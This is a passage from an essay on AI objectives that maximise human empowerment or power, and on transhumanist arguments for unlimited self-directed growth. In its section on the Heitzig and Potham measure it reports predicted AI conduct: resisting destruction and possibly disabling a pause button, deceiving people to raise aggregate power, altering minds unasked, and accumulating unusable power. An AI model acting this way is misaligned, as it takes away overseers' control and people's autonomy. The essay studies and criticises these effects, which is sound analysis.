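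Klyubin and colleagues suggest that living things in general do well to seek empowerment. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, and money gives a person more options. An agent can increase its empowerment by moving to a place where its actions have more effect, or by changing its own senses and limbs. The second is a kind of growth, and the definition sets no limit on it, but the growth doesn't have to be useful. An animal that lived in total darkness and could produce a flash of light would have more empowerment if it kept its eyes than if it lost them, even if it had no use for the flash.

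### Cannell's proposal

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes building AIs that maximise the empowerment of others. He begins by asking readers what they would like to become in a thousand or a million years, and says he hopes to become posthuman. He argues that more knowledge, health, wealth and influence will make people better able to get whatever they want in the long run, so an AI could help them without a detailed model of their values. He admits that such an AI would be hard to tell from a selfish one, because both would start by gathering power for themselves.

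Cannell cites an experiment in which a simulated assistant opened a door for another agent and then got out of its way, without knowing what that agent wanted. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel with a reward at the end, because an agent inside the tunnel would have few options. People often choose to limit their options, for example when they marry or spend ten years on one book.

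One commenter objected that an AI like this would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them, and might brainwash them into wanting more power. Cannell agreed that long-term planning favours saving, and suggested using a model of people's actual values for the short term. He thought brainwashing would be pointless because the AI could create wealth more effectively than people. But he expected that human minds would eventually limit human empowerment, and that the AI would then try to change those minds, probably in people's long-term interest. People would grow as a result, but the growth would be self-directed only if they chose the changes.

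Maximising empowerment can also leave people unable to achieve anything they want, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and there is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. A robot can either make the board work and block the goals, or make the goals reachable and freeze the board.

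With the board working, the person can flip one switch or none at each move. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals open, she can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the board.

### From goals to individual power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, avoid this problem by starting with goals. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, sets out a first version of their measure. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives most of it from axioms, conditions that any reasonable measure should arguably meet.

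A goal is a set of states of the world. For example, the goal of living by the sea includes every state in which the person lives by the sea. The AI doesn't guess which goals she actually has. It considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates how well she would do if she pursued each one, using a model of human behaviour that includes mistakes. Her goal-attainment capability, C, follows three rules:

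- If she has already attained the goal, C = 1.
- If events have come to an end without it, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C is γ times the value that C is expected to have at the next step, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

C is therefore her chance of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. The axioms require, for instance, that C be zero only if the goal is out of reach and that it rise when her prospects at the next step improve, but they don't fully determine the formula. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest formula that fits, and call this a pragmatic choice.

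Her individual power, I, combines her capabilities for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The axioms require the exponent ζ (zeta) to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham prefer 2. The following examples use ζ = 2 and ignore discounting and credit for goals already attained. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of two goals she chooses has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose among four goals but has only an even chance of attaining the one she chooses has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits, the same as someone with a single goal that she is certain to attain.

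Each axiom accounts for part of the formula. No goal counts more than any other, improving the prospects of one goal always adds power, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together with a technical condition, these requirements mean that I must depend on a sum with one term per goal. Making all goals equally more remote must not change which of two situations gives a person more power, so each term must be C raised to a fixed exponent. Concentrating a person's chances on fewer, more reliable goals must increase her power, so the exponent must be greater than 1. Her total power in two unrelated parts of life must equal the sum of her power in each, which is why the formula uses a logarithm. If she can choose any of 4 dinners and any of 8 films, she can have 4 × 8 = 32 different evenings, and the logarithm turns this product into the sum 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

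The argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 is based on symmetry. A person who can choose any of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. If chance picks the outcome regardless of what she does, chance has all the power, so her score should arguably be −log₂ k, which it is only when ζ is 2.

This measure correctly gives the lowest possible score to a person at the board of switches, because she can attain none of her goals. Empowerment and individual power also differ in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, which ruled out cases like the useless board. The two measures still ranked situations only moderately similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

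### Combining different people's power

An AI that empowers one person can harm others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an experiment in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56% of the environments tested. An AI that serves many people therefore needs a way to combine their power. Heitzig and Potham define aggregate power, P, as follows:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

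There is one term for each person, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure favours the weak. The axioms allow any ξ above zero, while the 2025 version recommended at least 1. If ξ is 1, each person's term is simply one divided by the number of goals she can effectively attain. Going from 4 goals to 8 shrinks the term by an eighth, but going from 1,000 goals to a million shrinks it by less than a thousandth. The table shows what this means for two people:

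| First person's power | Second person's power | P, with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| 3 bits | 2 bits | 1.42 |
| 10 bits | 2 bits | 1.99 |
| Unlimited | 2 bits | 2 |
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 |

One person's rise to unlimited power adds no more to P than one extra bit for each of them.

This result is deliberate. One axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged. Another requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. Only this formula satisfies both axioms together with conditions like those for individual power. Replacing the second axiom with one under which some losses are too great for anyone else's gains to offset leads to the same formula. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

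This protection can fail when several people gain, though. Suppose three people can each attain two goals, and the AI could take one goal away from the first person to benefit the others. If ξ is 1, no gain to just one of the others could justify this, but gains to both could if each could then attain more than four goals. To protect one person's last real choice from the combined gains of eight billion others who also started with two goals, ξ would have to be about 33. P would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

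P also falls whenever someone with finite power joins the population. One person with 2 bits of power gives a P of 2, and two such people give a P of 1, although the first person has lost no power. An AI that maximized P would therefore have a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise, but don't solve them.

A final formula combines P across future times and uncertain outcomes, giving less weight to later times. The axioms permit several forms of this formula, and Heitzig and Potham choose versions that discourage the AI from gambling with people's power or sacrificing it at one time to increase it at another. They also have the AI maximise only "softly", so that it usually but not always takes the highest-scoring action, in case the measure leaves out something important.

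### What an AI with this objective would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid. A locked door stood between a simulated human and its goal square, and the robot wasn't told which square that was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Most of their other results come from mathematical models of simple situations, and they call for tests with real people.

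Some of the predicted behaviour is attractive. The AI would tell people in advance how it would respond to their commands, because people can plan better when they know what each command will do. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one model where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks once before acting. It would usually divide resources equally.

They also expect it to avoid overwhelming people with options, because people choose badly from long menus. But their formula still allows fairly long menus. Suppose a woman is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. With ζ at 2, the AI would offer her about 19 options, and she would choose the one she wanted only slightly more than half the time. Many people would prefer a shorter menu.

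The AI would typically let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might disable even the pause button if it thought people relied on it heavily or would pause it too often. People's authority over this AI would therefore be incomplete, since it could take away their veto if it judged that they would have more power without one.

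Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge other side effects. In one of their models, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. Fewer than half have labels that humans can read. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because passing on switches that people can't use would only delay the next box. It ends up with more power than the human, although it never sought power for itself. Similarly, an AI doing scientific research might share the findings people could understand and be the only one able to use the rest.

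The AI might also deceive people. In another model, two people can each cooperate or not. If they have correct beliefs about each other, one is certain to attain her goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the AI convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. The AI misleads them because this raises the aggregate. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs, but they say it isn't clear that such deception is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's power overall. On most accounts of autonomy, the two people would still have good reason to object.

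In a third model, the AI decides whether to let a person have a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. With typical settings, it would do so only if the chance of her taking the pill at any given step was below about one in a million. That may be reasonable for a coma pill, but an AI that reasoned this way might also withhold a brain enhancement that usually worked and occasionally caused permanent damage, even from someone who understood the risk and wanted it.

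### Whether the measure captures growth

Individual power suits the growth criterion well in some ways. It counts goals that a person could attain, whether or not she pursues them, so it includes the larger memory that the beekeeper could acquire but never does. Individual power also has no upper limit. Neither does aggregate power, provided that everyone gains. If ξ is 1, giving each person one more bit of power always adds one bit to P, however powerful they already are.

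P treats growth by one person differently. Suppose everyone in Care has 10 bits of power, while in Open growth one woman has 1,000 bits and her brother has 9. If we count only these two people in Open growth and two people in Care, and set ξ to 1, Care scores very slightly higher. P is deliberately designed to protect the weak, which is sensible for an AI that might otherwise devote everything to one favoured person. As a criterion of growth, however, P gives the woman's 990 extra bits almost no weight, even if her growth took nothing from her brother. P also builds in one answer to the separate question of whether people who grow at different speeds can live together fairly.

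The example may also underrate the brother. He could choose to enlarge his own mind, and the measure should count everything he could then do. How much this adds to his score depends largely on discounting. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a year, a mind that would take him a thousand years to build has a C of about 0.00004, even if he is certain to succeed, and squaring this gives about two billionths. Heitzig and Potham discount because goals can become irrelevant with time, but that is a poor reason to ignore slow growth in people who might live for millennia.

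This defect is fairly easy to repair. Raising γ to 0.9999 would increase the same C to about 0.90. But γ also affects everyday behaviour. In the model of confirmation, the same change would make the AI ask three times before carrying out an order.

A more serious difficulty is that whoever writes the list of possible goals largely decides how much a growth ceiling matters. Suppose the AI's designers list 1,000 goals within the human range and 24 beyond it, and someone can attain them all. A ceiling that kept her within the human range would reduce her measured capacity by only 0.03 bits. If the designers had divided the posthuman goals into a million variations, the same ceiling would reduce it by about 10 bits, even though her life would be the same in both cases. This happens because the measure treats all goals alike. That is another deliberate choice, made to stop the AI from deciding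 that some people's aims are worth more than others'.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list can distort the measure, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This would include posthuman states if the AI's model contained them. But it would also make every setting of the useless switches a goal, which brings back much of the problem with empowerment. And some of what people would want after growing may not appear in any model built beforehand, just as Conitzer's ants couldn't have listed the goals of an ant that understood other planets.

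The measure also leaves out who directs the growth. Because C depends on how reliably people choose, Heitzig and Potham note that the AI would have a reason to prefer situations in which people choose better. It might teach them, which would be welcome, but it might also improve their minds without asking. A woman who wanted to stay as she was could no longer achieve that goal, but it would be one among thousands, and her new abilities could easily offset the loss in the total.

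The measure also does not distinguish a growth ceiling from a natural limit. C depends only on how likely each course of events is, so a law against large minds would lower it as much as a law of physics with the same effect. This is reasonable if we only want to know what people can achieve, but the growth criterion also depends on whether someone else is holding them back.

Heitzig and Potham mention a more modest option, which is to use their formulas as a constraint. The AI could pursue other aims, such as helping the person it works for, as long as it didn't let people's aggregate power decline in the long run. It would not need to decide how much anyone's growth was worth, and the weak would keep much of their protection. But this constraint might still permit the limit in Care, because people limited to the best present human ability could have at least as much power as they have today.

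## Growth without a fixed limit: the transhumanist case

An AI that only kept people's power from declining could leave the limit in Care in place. Transhumanists would object, because they want people to be free to use technology to live far longer, think better and feel more than any human can today. Much of the case for judging a future by its room for growth comes from their writing.

### The Extropian Principles

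According to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the first comprehensive and explicit statement of transhumanism was a list of principles by the philosopher Max More. He built them around "extropy", his word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has republished, called for "boundless expansion", meaning more intelligence, wisdom and personal power, an unlimited lifespan, and an end to natural, social, biological and psychological limits on what people can become.

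In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) expanded the list from five principles to seven and made self-direction a principle of its own. The existing principle of self-transformation means continually improving oneself morally, intellectually and physically, by anything from critical thinking to changing one's brain. Self-direction means deciding for oneself whether and how to change. More thinks that because people have competing desires, they need a clear idea of what they want to become as well as freedom from interference, and that having this idea also makes them harder to manipulate.

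More wants people to be in charge of their own lives and "neither to rule nor to be ruled". He also objects to anyone who stops people from experimenting on themselves just because the experiments look unsafe. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) narrowed this objection to cases where "mature, sound minds" are coerced, and made an exception for self-protection. Under either version, Oversight's ban on radical enhancement would be wrong even though humans impose it.

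The principles are partly a guide to living. Max More praises people who choose "challenge over comfort", but many people prefer comfort, and a future isn't worse just because most of the people in it do.

Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, avoids this problem by making the core value the chance to explore ways of living that present humans can't reach, which nobody has to take. He thinks people differ too much in what would improve them for anyone to impose a single standard, and cites eugenics and Soviet attempts to create better people as warnings. In his view, society may restrict choices that seriously affect others, but other people's disgust is normally not enough to justify a restriction.

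Bostrom adds three conditions. The world must be safe from existential catastrophe, technology must keep advancing, and everyone should ideally have the chance to become posthuman. Care meets the second condition but clearly fails the third. It might also meet the first, because Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, and Care's AIs also originated on Earth and could go on growing without us.

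### Bostrom on becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, gives the most detailed defence of growth beyond the human range. He picks out three central capacities:

- Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive.
- Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the ability to appreciate music or humour.
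- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

Someone who goes far beyond the human range in just one of these is posthuman, so a person who stayed as fit as a 30-year-old for five centuries would qualify, even with an ordinary memory.

Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of being would be very good, and that for most people alive today, there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be very good for them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. It might be wonderful to be Haydn, but an ordinary man wouldn't benefit from turning into Haydn if he lost all his memories and goals in the process.

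Bostrom describes a gradual change to make the second thesis plausible. At first your bad knee heals, you concentrate more easily and you hear structure in music that you used to miss. You watch less television and take up the saxophone. All of this is still within the human range. By your 170th birthday, you listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, and you and your friends speak a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts no present human could have.

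Each step in the story is attractive, but Bostrom chose them all. He could as easily have described someone who grew bored with her friends, then music, and then everything. He claims only that some posthuman lives would be good.

He sorts objections into five levels:

| Level | Objection |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody can create posthumans. |
| 1 | The attempt would be too difficult, risky or expensive. |
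| 2 | Posthumans would be bad for society, for example by increasing inequality. |
| 3 | Posthuman lives would be worse than human lives. |
| 4 | Posthuman lives might be better, but becoming posthuman would still be bad for us. |

Bostrom addresses only levels 3 and 4. If he is right, posthuman lives are worth wanting, but pursuing them could still be wrong because of the danger or the effect on everyone else.

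### The argument in premises

More and Bostrom don't discuss growth as a way to rank futures that contain superintelligence. But their writing suggests an argument for using it that way:

1. Greater capacities would open up goods that are now closed to us.
2. Nobody can yet say which of these goods are best.
3. Each person is the right author of her own development.
4. An unused capacity, including the capacity to grow, costs its holder nothing.
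5. Therefore a future that keeps growth open is better than one that doesn't, other things being equal.

The argument doesn't assume that everyone would grow, or that those who did would be better people.

### Would greater capacities open up new goods?

Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and the sea stretching to the horizon. He can't say what is out there, but it would be strange if the valley contained everything worth having. Similarly, human minds can have only a small fraction of all possible thoughts and feelings, so they probably can't have all the best ones.

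In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, a small-brained relative of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe might have foreseen that greater intelligence would improve their hunting, but they could not have foreseen that it would also make poetry possible.

Many people expect higher intelligence to make the world worse, for instance by making people more competitive or better at inventing weapons. Bostrom and Ord suspect that this expectation partly reflects status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to a very reliable supply, and the other to a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, 60.2% preferred the service they had and 5.7% chose the other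 group's. In the second, the figures were 58.3% and 5.8%.

The reversal test is a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks that raising human intelligence would be bad, we ask whether lowering it would be good. Almost nobody thinks so. But if she thinks both changes would be bad, she must believe that intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most points on a curve aren't local optima, so she needs to explain why the current level would be one.

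Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and we would have to replace our doors and beds. Evolution may also have produced the best value for some traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. But Bostrom and Ord doubt that it did so for intelligence. Larger brains needed more food when food was scarce and made birth more dangerous, but both problems have eased. Evolution also selects for reproduction rather than for a good life.

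A second version of the test deals with the costs and risks of change. Suppose a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and people use a permanent enhancement to compensate. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than before. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. If the extra intelligence is worth keeping here, it is hard to see why its consequences would be bad if there had never been any poison.

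We can apply the test to the ceiling in Care. Few people would want the AIs to lower it to the ability of an average adult. The AIs would then have to explain why raising it would also be bad, and why the right level is where evolution and education have left the best humans so far. They might answer that people with greater ability would endanger others. That could be a good reason for a limit, but it is compatible with greater ability opening up new goods.

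The reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes. Bostrom and Ord point out in a footnote that a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak, past which further increases make things worse. Doubling our memory might be good even if multiplying it by a million would be terrible. The test therefore supports small enhancements more strongly than a jump to a vastly more capable mind.

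It also can't show that new goods exist, because removing a bias against change doesn't identify anything worth changing for. Bostrom looks for evidence of new goods in people who are already talented. He thinks gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music, which suggests that the rewards of ability don't run out near the top of the human range. But he admits that the musicians may have become so good because they were already unusually keen. The valley and the Australopithecus are better reasons to expect new goods, though they don't show how valuable those goods would be.

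### Does our ignorance favour growth?

Bostrom compares people, who can't yet appreciate posthuman goods, to children who can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it after becoming perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On that theory, posthuman goods could already be among our values. A person who explored them would be finding out what she cares about, and would not have to give up her present values first.

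But not knowing what posthuman lives would be like is also a reason for caution. Bostrom grants that some would be wretched, and recommends careful, incremental exploration. That makes sense if people can reverse the changes they make, or if others can learn from the mistakes of those who can't.

Nobody can yet say which kinds of mind would be best for each of us, but a superintelligent AI might work it out, much as parents know that their children will one day see the point of romance. If so, we would no longer need to explore to find out. The case for letting people choose their own growth would then depend mostly on whether the choice is properly theirs.

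### Is each person the right author of her own growth?

Bostrom's evidence about old age supports the idea that people are better judges of their own lives than others are. In one study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. The patients were willing to give up much less time than the people making decisions for them assumed.

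Yet people are poor judges of lives they have not lived. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find life worth living. Bostrom uses this to argue that healthy 90-year-olds know better than 20-year-olds whether it is good to be 90. By the same reasoning, posthumans would know better than we do whether it is good to be posthuman, and a person thinking about a distant form of growth is poorly placed to judge it.

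Gradual growth reduces the problem. Someone who has doubled her memory and lived with it for a few years can judge well whether it was worth doing, and has some idea what doubling it again would be like. Her approval still isn't conclusive, because the change might have altered what she approves of. If an enhancement made people like every enhancement, for example, they would approve of it regardless of its other effects. She would be wise to listen to friends who haven't had the enhancement, and to make sure she can reverse it.

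A superintelligence might still predict better than a person could which changes she would be glad of. But by Raz's standard, deciding for oneself can matter more than getting the best answer, and choosing what kind of mind to have is plausibly such a case. The AI could advise her without deciding for her. This makes individual choice reasonable for changes that a person can understand, but less so for a change so large that she can't imagine the result.

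### Does an unused capacity cost nothing?

*Dworkin on Choice* (Green 2012, Pomona College) summarizes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's argument that an extra option can hurt even people who are free to ignore it. One of his targets is John Rawls, who held that people choosing principles for their society would want the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for others, since anyone who didn't want so much could choose not to use it. Dworkin replies that everyone else gets the liberty too, so a man who never pollutes the river may still object to a general freedom to pollute it.

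Options can also hurt people by changing what others expect of them. In a class discussion of Dworkin's article at Pomona College, students considered a prenatal test that reveals a problem with a pregnancy. Once the test exists, even parents who never wanted to make a decision have to make one, and other people may press them to decide one way or the other. Others can also more easily hold the parents responsible for having the child, and so refuse them help.

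The unenhanced brother in Open growth could suffer in the same way. Today nobody blames a man for failing to remember every conversation he has had with his wife. If he could easily acquire a perfect memory, his forgetting would start to look like a choice. His employer might think so too. He could still refuse the enhancement, but he could no longer say that he couldn't help forgetting.

Bostrom describes a similar conflict, though for a different purpose. Mr. Bloggs is a devoted husband whose wife strongly wants him not to become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might benefit him greatly, but it could still be bad for him overall because he would break the commitment that matters most to him. Bostrom reasonably answers that most people have no such commitment. But the couple has to face this question only because enhancement is possible.

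Having many options may also make a person less satisfied with the one they pick. *Harmful Options*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a luxury car that looks impressive beside an ordinary one but disappointing beside a Ferrari, a Mustang and a Prius, each of which is better in some way. Someone choosing among a thousand possible minds might similarly regret not choosing the others.

None of this shows that people already have enough choice. *Do We Have Too Much Choice* argues against theorists who seem to think that more choice stops mattering near the level that well-off citizens of rich liberal countries have today. It counts Dworkin among them. If the objection worked in general, it would also count against literacy. A person who can't read is worse off when most people can than when hardly anyone could, but few of us would oppose teaching people to read for that reason.

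The claim that an unused capacity does no harm is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that the option to grow usually harms people less than being denied it would harm those who want it. Societies could reduce the harm further, for instance by forbidding employers to demand enhancement. The corrected argument creates a presumption in favour of keeping the option to grow, which serious enough harms could outweigh.

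### What makes growth self-directed

If the right to choose carries so much of the argument, it matters what counts as choosing. Growth is self-directed to the extent that the person who grows:

- starts the change, either by seeking it or by knowingly accepting an offer;
- chooses its direction and pace, and can revise both along the way; and
- can stop it at any stage and remain as she then is.

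Self-direction is a matter of degree. A schoolgirl doesn't decide to go to school and can't leave, but she directs part of her growth when she chooses to read about volcanoes. Puberty isn't self-directed at all. The wish to grow must also be the person's own, because if an AI secretly planted it, the AI would have started the change.

The definition doesn't require people to work hard or do everything themselves. A violinist directs her own growth even though she pays a teacher, follows his exercises and plays an instrument she couldn't build.

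### Growth or a gift?

More warns against faith that promises progress "as a gift bestowed on us by superior forces", and he thinks waiting for such gifts makes people passive. He had God, the state or extraterrestrials in mind, but the description also fits a superintelligence rather well.

Bostrom is less worried about where abilities come from. He compares them to health, which is just as valuable if a doctor restores it in an afternoon, rather than to an Olympic medal, whose value depends on winning it fairly. He accepts that effort might add to the value of a capacity, but argues that posthuman capacities could be extremely valuable even if people acquired them without effort.

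Suppose an AI can grant any upgrade instantly. A woman asks it for fluent Portuguese and has it the next morning. She started the change, chose the pace and knew quite precisely what she was getting, since she already speaks one language. She couldn't stop halfway, but there was little process to interrupt. Her growth was self-directed, although the AI did all the work.

Now suppose she asks to become a thousand times wiser by morning. She again starts the change and chooses the pace. But she can't say what a mind a thousand times wiser would be like, so the AI must decide nearly everything, including what she will find funny and whom she will still enjoy talking to. She can't revise the plan along the way. Although she asked for the change, it is mostly a gift from the AI. The person who wakes up may be delighted, but the AI largely chose the tastes by which she judges the result.

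She could reach the same mind in a hundred steps, living with each for a year and deciding what to change next. The growth would then be mostly her own. Bostrom similarly recommends gradual changes, with each step "freely and competently chosen", though his aim is to ensure that she remains the same person.

An improvement received as a gift may still be worth having. Someone with severe dementia can't direct her recovery, and it would be cruel to withhold a cure for that reason. A gift can also make later growth possible, as the cure would. Gifts therefore needn't count against a future under the self-directed growth criterion. But a future in which AIs gave everyone a finished posthuman mind and allowed no further changes would rate poorly, however impressive the minds were.

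### What "unlimited" means

As a criterion, unlimited growth means only that nobody else sets a ceiling on how far a person can grow. More's phrase "without bound" might suggest that people have to become infinitely large, which may be physically impossible, but the criterion doesn't require this. Someone who stops growing because she has reached the limits of physics, or because she likes her mind as it is, has still had unlimited room to grow. A person in Care who stops at the permitted maximum has not had that room, even if he would never have gone further.

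Having no fixed limit on growth might matter more the longer people live. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that an extremely long life would become static or repetitive unless mental growth continued. Someone who lives a million years is much more likely to reach a limit on human ability than someone who lives eighty.

### Growing to stay relevant

People might also want to grow because they would otherwise lose control of the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this case in a 2023 essay. Nielsen (2023) quotes the essay at length and responds to it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*.

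Buterin asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. Even Banks's Culture novels disappointed him, because the machines are completely in charge and the humans serve as their pawns. But he doesn't think people could simply stay in charge. They would know and understand less than the machines, so civilisations that insisted on human control would lose any competition with those that didn't. The machines might also talk people into giving up control. Buterin asks you to imagine that you are legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that you could persuade the child to sign a paper setting you free.

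He finds it hard to see how people could avoid becoming pets if AIs remain separate from them. He therefore favours tools that enhance human thinking, including brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine. If people took part in each step of a decision, they would also have less reason to hand the planning to an AI. Because these interfaces could read from and write to people's minds, he wants an open-source movement focused on security to lead their development.

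Nielsen, a physicist, is more pessimistic. He argues that technology gives control to the people who make it, even when the designs are public. He could in principle change his browser, which is open source, but in practice he uses it as it comes. The more of our minds we build from such tools, the more we depend on the toolmakers. A superintelligence might give people back some control by rewriting their tools on request, but he thinks this would help only a little, because saying exactly what you want is a rare skill, as film directors know. This is also a problem for self-directed growth, since a person who can't specify the mind she wants has to leave much of the design to someone else.

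Nielsen questions the premise too, pointing out that chess computers far outplay humans but haven't taken over the world championship. But people exclude computers from the championship. Excluding AIs from an economy or a war would be harder, because a rival who used them would gain an advantage.

Merging with machines might not keep people in control either. If the added machinery did nearly all the thinking, the human part could end up like Buterin's eight-year-old, formally in charge of a system that can talk it into anything. This would depend on how much the person's own understanding grew along with the machinery.

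The idea has remained attractive. Musk has backed brain technology for much the same reason as Buterin. Barnett, who suggests that people might upload their minds and join the AIs, is less worried because he doubts that losing power would be so bad. But AI has become far more capable since Buterin wrote in 2023, so anyone hoping to keep up now has much further to go.

For Buterin and Musk, growth is useful because it protects authority. This is a weaker reason to want growth than the goods it might open up, because it disappears if people can keep control in some other way. It also isn't a reason to let people grow as they like. If people have to enlarge their minds fast enough to match the AIs, the AIs set the pace, and a beekeeper who is happy with her memory must change it or lose her influence. In Oversight, she could keep both her vote and the mind she has if the institutions worked.

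## Limits on growth set by more powerful agents

Buterin was disappointed by the Culture because its machines are completely in charge. Fifteen years before he wrote, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a different problem, that its people never outgrow being human.

In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes about thirty trillion people who lack nothing material. They usually live three and a half to four centuries, mostly at a physical age of about twenty-five. They can switch off pain, change sex over the course of a year and release drugs into their own blood at will. Genetic changes make them more intelligent than their ancestors, though "not immensely" so. AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the large habitats. The ships don't need human crews, and Banks describes the status of the people aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

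### Yudkowsky's two complaints

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, objects that people in the Culture don't grow and that superior minds have taken the leading role. He notes that anyone who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. People don't seem to get any smarter as they age, and they die after about four hundred years. He thinks they should obviously grow into Minds.

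He illustrates the complaint about the leading role with C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children are supposed to save that country from a witch, but the lion Aslan musters the army and defeats her, and the children play no important part. In the same way, people in the Culture do good works in other civilisations that the Minds could do better and faster. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska similarly calls machines the protagonists of the novel *Excession*, and quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the plot unfolds over the humans' heads.

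Solving one problem wouldn't solve the other. People would have the leading role if the Minds left, but they wouldn't grow if their abilities stayed the same. If the Minds stayed, people might be minor characters for thousands of years even if anyone could grow into a Mind. Yudkowsky separates the two problems by asking readers to suppose that they already have long life, health and the promise of growth, and then asking whether they would still want new superintelligences "on your same playing field". He would prefer existing people to remain the main characters, at least for now.

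One commenter replied that he would never be the main character anyway, so the Minds would take nothing from him. Almost no one will have the leading role in history, but many people who will never cure a disease would still like a human to find the cure. The complaint is therefore stronger on behalf of humanity than of any one person.

### Growing at a "eudaimonic rate"

Yudkowsky would like people to grow into Minds at "some eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", meaning a pace at which their lives stay good as they grow. He doesn't say how fast that is. It could be too slow if people got bored, or too fast if they changed again before making sense of the last change. Once people had grown enough, they would decide what to do with the galaxy and whom to create. They might create new people as Minds from the start, or give them emotions that wouldn't make them feel overshadowed. Until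 then, he wants any superintelligence to lack consciousness, so that it would be a tool and not a rival character.

A commenter pointed out that the best pace of growth will differ between people, and that among six billion people, someone's will be "really really fast". That person would become a Mind long before anyone else and could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. The commenter also thought it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others weren't ready for it.

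Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could separate people who grow too fast from everyone else, or run their minds more slowly. Suppose Ana's abilities double with every year she experiences, and Ben's double every ten. If Ana's mind ran at a tenth of the speed of Ben's, both would double once a decade by the calendar, and Ana would still grow as fast as she liked in her own experienced time. Another reader objected that people would care a great deal about how fast they ran, and would struggle to stay friends with anyone who ran at a different speed, so society would splinter. Even this proposal, which Yudkowsky designed around human growth, needs a stronger agent to control the pace.

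### In defence of the Culture

A reader called conscious bob gave the longest defence of the Culture, pointing out that people join and leave it all the time. Those who want to be stronger can apply to its secret service, which gives its agents powerful upgrades. People and Minds form friendships, and all sentient beings have equal status. Most people just don't want to become AIs, and they think it's rude for a human to take an AI's form.

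Another reader argued that people need the Minds for protection, because some humans will always seek glory through war. But he agreed it was strange that people don't become Minds, since doing so on one's deathbed seemed reasonable to him. A third recalled the composer in *Look to Windward* who asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, but it tells him that this doesn't diminish his achievement, just as a helicopter that can reach a summit doesn't diminish a climber's.

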